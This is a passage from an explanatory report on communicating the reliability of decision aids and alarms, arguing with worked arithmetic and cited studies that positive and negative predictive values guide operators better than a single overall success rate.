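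The hit rate is especially hard to measure when events are rare, because it uses only the cases with an event. With 100 events, a hit rate of 87% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. At a base rate of 30%, an evaluator would need about 330 cases to find that many events. At 1%, it would take about 10,000. The correct rejection rate would then be based on 9,900 cases and have a margin of less than 1 point. The overall success rate would be almost as precise, so a report could give a precise overall figure for a detector whose hit rate remained uncertain.

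If the evaluator divided those 100 events equally among ten kinds of terrain, each would have only ten. A detector that found all ten events in one kind of terrain could still have a true hit rate there as low as about 74%.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. In the intensive-care study by Drew and colleagues, one patient produced 45% of the judged alarms, many of them for the same reason. A thousand alarms from one patient are much weaker evidence about the next patient than a thousand alarms from different patients would be.

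### Precise averages and rough specific figures

An evaluator can estimate how well an aid performs in one situation from its average over all cases or from its results in that situation alone. The average is more precise, but it is wrong to the extent that the aid performs differently in that situation, and collecting more cases of the same mixture will not correct this error. The results from that situation alone measure the right quantity, but they give a rougher estimate that may be off by chance.

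Suppose the evaluator has tested the aid described at the start of this section on 90 easy cases and 10 hard ones. The aid's true success rate in hard cases is 45%, so using its overall rate of 90% as the estimate for those cases would be wrong by 45 percentage points. An estimate from the 10 hard cases alone would typically be wrong by about 16 points (its standard error), which is imprecise but much closer.

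If the aid were correct in 90% of easy cases and 85% of hard ones, the overall figure would be 89.5%, only 4.5 points too high for the hard cases. A figure based on ten hard cases would typically be wrong by about 11 points, so the average would be the better guide, even though it combines easy and hard cases. As a rough rule, a separate figure is worth using when reliability in that situation differs from the average by more than the separate figure's standard error.

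The evaluator usually does not know the true difference, but can combine the overall and condition-specific figures. Suppose an aid is correct in 90% of all cases but was correct in only 6 of 10 at night. The 60% has a standard error of about 15 points. If experience with similar aids suggests that reliability also typically varies by about 15 points across conditions, the evaluator should weight the two figures roughly equally, which gives an estimate of 75% for night. As more night cases accumulate, the evaluator should give the night figure more weight.

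An evaluator who searches many small groups of cases for weaknesses will find some that are not real. Suppose an aid is correct 90% of the time in every situation, and the evaluator divides 200 test cases into 20 groups of ten. One or two groups will probably have a success rate of 70% or lower by chance. An operator who was told that these were weaknesses would waste effort checking the aid in those situations. A weakness in fog or darkness is more credible if the evaluator had reason to suspect it before looking at the results, or if it appears again in new cases.

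## When one figure is enough

The argument for giving operators predictive values instead of an overall success rate has three premises:

1. The operator has to choose what to do after an alert or after silence.
2. The best choice depends on the probability of an event given that output, and on the costs of misses, false alarms and checks.
3. PPV and NPV state that probability.

If all three are true, an operator who knows the costs and both predictive values can always make the best choice. An operator who knows only the overall success rate will sometimes make the same choice, and we can use simple arithmetic to work out when.

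Van Calster, Collins and colleagues also consider predictive values more relevant to medical decisions than hit rates (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, 2024). However, each premise needs some qualification.

### Operators with evidence of their own

As in Meyer and Kuchar's analysis, an operator who opens the photographs should still use the predictive values to set how much evidence to require. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to an experiment on how efficiently people use aids, gives a formula for cases in which both kinds of error are equally bad. The operator should report an event when the evidence is at least this many times as likely with an event as without one:

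(1 − *p*) / *p*

Here *p* is the probability of an event given the aid's output. For the 50-case detector, *p* is 54% after an alert and 8% after silence, so the operator should require a ratio of 0.85 after an alert and 12 after silence. An operator who thought that every output was 74% likely to be right would require only 0.35 and 2.8, and so would report threats too readily in both cases.

Suppose this operator has a d' of 2, knows the base rate, looks at every set of photographs and makes errors independently of the detector. Working alone, they would be right in about 86% of cases. With the detector, they would be right in 87% if they used the overall figure and 89% if they used the predictive values. These differences are small, but an operator who uses the overall figure misses most of the improvement the detector could provide.

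### Costs that people disagree about

Van Calster and colleagues discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common recommendation is advanced surgery if the probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%.

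In a test on 894 women, the model put 316 below the 10% threshold, and 20 of them had malignant tumours. Its NPV was therefore 94%, which means a woman in this group had a 6% chance of malignancy. A surgeon who knew only that she was in the group should choose conservative surgery if their own threshold was 10% and advanced surgery if it was 5%. Surgeons who weigh the possible harms differently can use the same predictive value, although it doesn't settle the decision by itself.

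Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrating trust makes sense only for well-defined problems, in which people know the options, the possible outcomes and what counts as correct. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI for advice at a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. The AI correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground. Knowing how often the AI finds the shorter path would not have helped the hiker decide whether to wait or turn back.

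This objection is strong for open-ended advice but weaker for alarms, where the operator has only a few options and an organisation can at least estimate how serious each mistake would be. It also applies to the overall success rate, which requires defining a correct output.

### Base rates that nobody knows

Predictive values are accurate only if they are calculated with the right base rate, which designers often don't know. But an operator may not need to know the base rate precisely. Suppose an operator loses 10 points for each miss or false alarm and 2 points for each check, and a check always reveals the truth. By the earlier decision rule, an alert is worth checking if PPV is between 20% and 80%, and silence is not worth checking if NPV is above 80%.

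If the 50-case detector's hit and correct rejection rates stay the same, the operator should check alerts and accept silences at any base rate from about 8% to 56%. Knowing only that threats are present in between 10% and 50% of cases is therefore enough to choose this policy. Over the same range, the overall success rate would be between 70% and 79%, and an operator who relied on it would check everything. Van Calster and colleagues note that evaluators can also calculate a model's expected cost for several assumed base rates.

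Manzey and colleagues also suggest that operators can estimate PPV and NPV fairly accurately from experience, but not the hit rate or false alarm rate.

A wrong base rate can still do harm. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide, with advice from an AI model, whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the model had learned from balanced data and another from data with too many dengue cases, as might happen if developers collected the data during an outbreak. People were worse at judging when to accept the second version's advice, and its bias and their own neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The experiment tested biased advice, so it is only indirect evidence of what would happen if operators received predictive values for the wrong base rate.

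Predictive values can also change when the base rate does not. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, tested a model that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in signals from wearable devices. Bench then added random noise to the signals, as a poor sensor might, and tested the model again. The predictive values changed, even though the condition was present in 38% of the 15,377 recordings both times.

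| Signals | Overall success likelihood | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 85% | 73% |
| With noise | 57% | 44% | 67% |

A doctor who still relied on either the original PPV or the original overall success rate would be badly misled. The risk of outdated figures is therefore a reason to keep measuring an aid's performance, but not to prefer the overall success rate.

### Alarms that are mostly false but still matter

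*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* gives car collision warnings as an example of the low PPV that rare events produce. A driver who learns that only 3% of warnings are true might stop responding to them.

If a miss loses 500 points and a check loses 2, checking an alert with a PPV of 3% is the better choice under the decision rule, because ignoring it loses 15 points on average. People may still ignore the alert because they focus on the low PPV and forget how large the penalty for a miss is.

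Bench's proposal to replace a model's confidence score with the expected loss from acting on its prediction could help here. A warning might then read "15 points if ignored, 2 if checked". In Bench's simplified screening model, the threshold for follow-up depended on the harm from a missed case. Follow-up was worthwhile when the probability of atrial fibrillation was at least 38% if a missed case carried a 2.5% annual risk of stroke, and at least 22% if that risk was 5.5%. A patient with a 30% probability would therefore warrant follow-up only at the higher stroke risk.

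Bench also used expected costs to decide which predictions to set aside. When the two kinds of error had very different costs and the system kept most of its predictions, this usually led to lower costs than setting aside the least confident predictions, though the benefit varied with the amount of noise. The comparison left out the cost of dealing with the predictions set aside, and Bench did not test whether doctors understand expected costs better than probabilities.

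Evidence from air traffic control suggests that experienced operators do not always dismiss alarms that are often false. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts at five facilities, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true alerts or respond to them late. They often acted before the alert sounded.

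This is more reassuring about controllers, who can watch the aircraft on radar and often don't need the alert, than about drivers or others who depend on a warning to notice the danger. It also doesn't show what happens at a PPV of 3%, since about half of these alerts were true. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined. But they didn't necessarily dismiss those alerts, because many were very brief and a controller may already have dealt with the problem.

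Withholding a low PPV from operators would not remove the danger, because they experience the false alarms anyway. Giving them a quick way to check alarms is likely to help more, as it did in the chemical-plant experiments.

### The burden of a second figure

Two percentages are harder to remember than one, especially for someone who monitors several aids. But an operator needs only one at a time, so a display could show PPV with each alert and NPV during silence. The operator would then not have to remember which was which.

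An instruction such as "check every alert and accept silence" would be even simpler than an overall success rate, but its writer needs to know both the positive and negative predictive values.

### When the overall figure equals both predictive values

The overall success rate is a weighted average of PPV and NPV, so if those two are equal, all three figures are the same. PPV equals NPV when:

hits / (hits + false alarms) = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses)

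Multiplying out the fractions and cancelling the term that appears on both sides leaves:

hits × misses = correct rejections × false alarms

The detector must produce as many hits per false alarm as correct rejections per miss, which means that hits times misses must equal correct rejections times false alarms. The 50-case detector is far from meeting this condition, because the two products are 26 (13 × 2) and 264 (24 × 11). Du and colleagues' more reliable detector does not meet it either, with products of 14 (14 × 1) and 124 (31 × 4).

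The same condition in terms of rates shows the influence of the base rate:

(base rate)² × hit rate × miss rate = (1 − base rate)² × correct rejection rate × false alarm rate

At a base rate of 50%, the squared terms cancel, so a detector that performs better than chance meets the condition only if its hit rate equals its correct rejection rate. The better aid in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* met it. Half of the products were faulty and both predictive values were 90%, so "90% reliable" described the aid completely. Experiments like this one are useful for studying how people use an aid, but they cannot show the problems an overall figure has when events are rare.

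At a base rate of 1%, a detector with a hit rate of 90% would need a false alarm rate of about 0.0009%, or one false alarm per 109,000 non-events, for its overall reliability, positive predictive value and negative predictive value to match, all at 99.9%. According to signal detection theory, this would require a sensitivity (d') of about 5.6, compared with 3 for Du and colleagues' better detector. At the same base rate, that detector's three figures would match only if its threshold were so high that it missed about 90% of events.

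### When both predictive values lead to the same choice

One figure is enough when PPV and NPV are equal, but it can also be enough when they differ. Suppose an operator loses 10 points for each error and 2 for each check, and so should check any output with less than an 80% chance of being right. The overall success rate always lies between PPV and NPV, so if both are above 80%, it is too, and an operator who relies on it will correctly follow every output. If both are below 80%, the operator will correctly check every output.

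The overall figure therefore misleads the operator only when the cut-off lies between the two predictive values, as it does for both of Du and colleagues' detectors. The table shows how many points an operator would lose in 50 cases.

| Policy | 50-case detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every output | 130 | 50 |
| Check every output | 100 | 100 |
| Check alerts and accept silences | 68 | 46 |

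The 50-case detector's overall figure of 74% is below 80%, so an operator who knew only that figure would check every case and lose 100 points. They would lose the same amount by checking every case without a detector. An operator who knew the predictive values would check only the 24 alerts and lose 68 points, 48 on the checks and 20 on the two misses.

The more reliable detector has an overall reliability of 90%. An operator who used only this figure would never check the outputs and would lose 50 points on five errors. Because PPV is only 78%, checking the 18 alerts is slightly better. The operator would then lose 36 points on checks and 10 on the one miss, but the saving of 4 points is too small to matter much. If one more of the 18 alerts had been true, following every output would have been better.

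Whether the second figure is useful depends on how many points the operator loses for each check. If an error still loses 10 points, the overall figure leads to the best policy for the 50-case detector when a check loses less than about 0.8 points or more than about 4.6. For the more reliable detector, the limits are about 0.3 and 2.2. Below the lower limit, the operator should check everything, and above the upper limit, the operator should check nothing.

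In the drone task, students given predictive values and students given the overall figure both had reason to follow every output, probably because checking had too great a downside. The two groups' similar total scores are therefore weak evidence about tasks in which the two kinds of information lead to different policies.

If misses and false alarms are not equally serious, alerts and silences have different cut-offs. The overall figure is then enough only if it is on the same side of the alert cut-off as PPV and the same side of the silence cut-off as NPV.

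A further exception is outputs that are wrong so often that the operator should disregard them without checking. At a base rate of 1%, the 50-case detector has an overall success rate of 69% and a PPV of 2.7%. With the original point values, an operator who relied on the 69% would check everything and lose 200 points in 100 cases, while one who ignored the detector and never reported a threat would lose 10.

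### Choosing whether to use an aid at all

A manager who decides whether to install an aid, or leave it switched on, makes one choice that covers all its outputs. If people will follow the aid without checking and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the manager can choose the option with the highest overall success rate. The 70% break-even point from the earlier experiments is a rough guide for this decision.

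*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows that judging a model by its accuracy amounts to assuming that misses and false alarms are equally harmful. Van Calster and colleagues find that accuracy can favour a model with incorrect probabilities unless the decision threshold is 50%, which is the right threshold when the two errors are equally harmful.

The ADNEX data show how choosing by accuracy can lead to the wrong option. In the table, a missed malignant tumour counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation, the ratio implied by the 10% threshold. The last row is a hypothetical rule.

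| Rule | Missed tumours | Unnecessary operations | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNEX with a 10% threshold | 20 | 164 | 79% | 344 |
| Advanced surgery for everyone | 0 | 460 | 49% | 460 |
| Hypothetical rule | 60 | 60 | 87% | 600 |

The most accurate rule has the highest cost. A manager should therefore compare the rules' expected costs, found by multiplying the number of each kind of error by its cost and adding the results. Something similar happened in practice with the ADNEX model. Its probabilities were too low on average, and when Van Calster and colleagues corrected them, its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell.

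Accuracy can also be a poor guide when all errors carry the same penalty but operators can check the detector's outputs. The two imaginary detectors described earlier were each right in 90 of 100 cases, but detector A made mostly false alarms and detector B mostly misses. If each error loses 10 points and each check loses 2, the best policy with A is to check its 26 alerts and trust it when it is silent, which loses 72 points. The best policy with B is never to check, which loses 100. A is the better choice because its errors are concentrated in a small group of outputs that are worth checking.

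### Aids with one kind of output

A single success rate may be enough for an aid that always gives the same kind of answer, such as one that picks the more familiar of two pictures, because the distinction between PPV and NPV does not apply to it. This holds only if the aid is about equally reliable whichever picture it picks and however difficult the choice is.

Different recommendations from one aid may still need separate reliability figures. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied an aid that helped people steer a simulated ship away from collisions. In their first experiment, the aid was right in 28 of the 32 trials (87.5%) in which it recommended a turn, and in all eight trials in which it recommended staying on course. Its overall reliability was 90%, which doesn't match the figure for either kind of recommendation, although the difference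 here is small.

One figure is sometimes enough, but it should be a predictive value. The occupants of a building can't check for fire every minute that a smoke detector is silent, so NPV has little influence on what they do from moment to moment. They need PPV when the alarm sounds. NPV still matters to whoever decides whether the building needs a second detector. One figure is also enough for the battlefield aid that was always right when it identified a soldier as friendly, because its user needs a probability only when it reports "unknown".

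### Too few cases to divide

A new aid may not yet have produced enough alerts for a useful PPV. Suppose it has been right in 16 of 20 cases, including 3 of its 4 alerts. The true PPV could plausibly be from about 30% to 95%, so the observed 75% is very weak evidence that alerts are less reliable than the overall 80%. An operator might reasonably use 80% for both outputs until there are more data.

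One overall figure is enough only if there is no reason to expect alerts and silences to differ in reliability. If events are rare, Bayes' theorem implies a low positive predictive value (PPV) even before the aid has issued an alert. If an aid has been right in 19 of 20 cases without ever alerting, its record provides no evidence of how reliable its alerts are. A manufacturer can make this clear by publishing the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, which also show how little evidence there is.

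### People who underuse reliable aids

Even the right figure may not change what people do. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people tried to detect signals with and without an aid. The aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task varied between participants. People never used the aid as well as they could have, and they fell furthest short when it was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when an aid can help most.

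Earlier work with a 93% reliable aid points to the same conclusion. Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with seven statistical models of how two decision-makers might combine their judgements. According to *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis that describes experiments with the same design, people's performance was closest to that of some of the least efficient models.

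One reason may be that people do not believe the figure. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which every participant used an aid that was 75% reliable, but different groups were told that it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. The group told the true figure later underestimated the aid's reliability, while the group told 90% estimated it more accurately. People may expect a machine to be perfect and therefore give its errors too much weight. This doesn't justify exaggerating an aid's reliability, since an operator who took the 90% literally could skip checks worth making.

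People may also overestimate themselves. In the product-sorting experiment where the better aid had predictive values of 90%, students rated their trust in it after training at about 3.4 out of 5. They had rated their confidence in their own unaided decisions at about 3.5, even though the aid was much better than they were at spotting faulty products. But more confident students did not use the aids any less, so overconfidence may not explain the underuse. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the task as teamwork and feel they should contribute, whether or not it helps.

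In the ship experiment, participants knew the aid was imperfect but not how reliable it was. They followed 72% of its correct turn recommendations and 68% of its wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Because most recommendations were correct, about six in seven of the ones they rejected were correct. When the aid was right, the ships passed about twice as far apart when participants followed its advice as when they rejected it.

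In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues gave half of the 56 participants a confidence score with each recommendation. Those who saw the scores followed 75% of recommendations and the others followed 72%, which was not a significant difference. But the scores were a poor guide to the aid's reliability. Recommendations with scores from 75% to 80% were always right, while those with scores from 65% to 69% were right 59% of the time. Participants who took the scores literally would have underestimated how much the recommendations differed in reliability.
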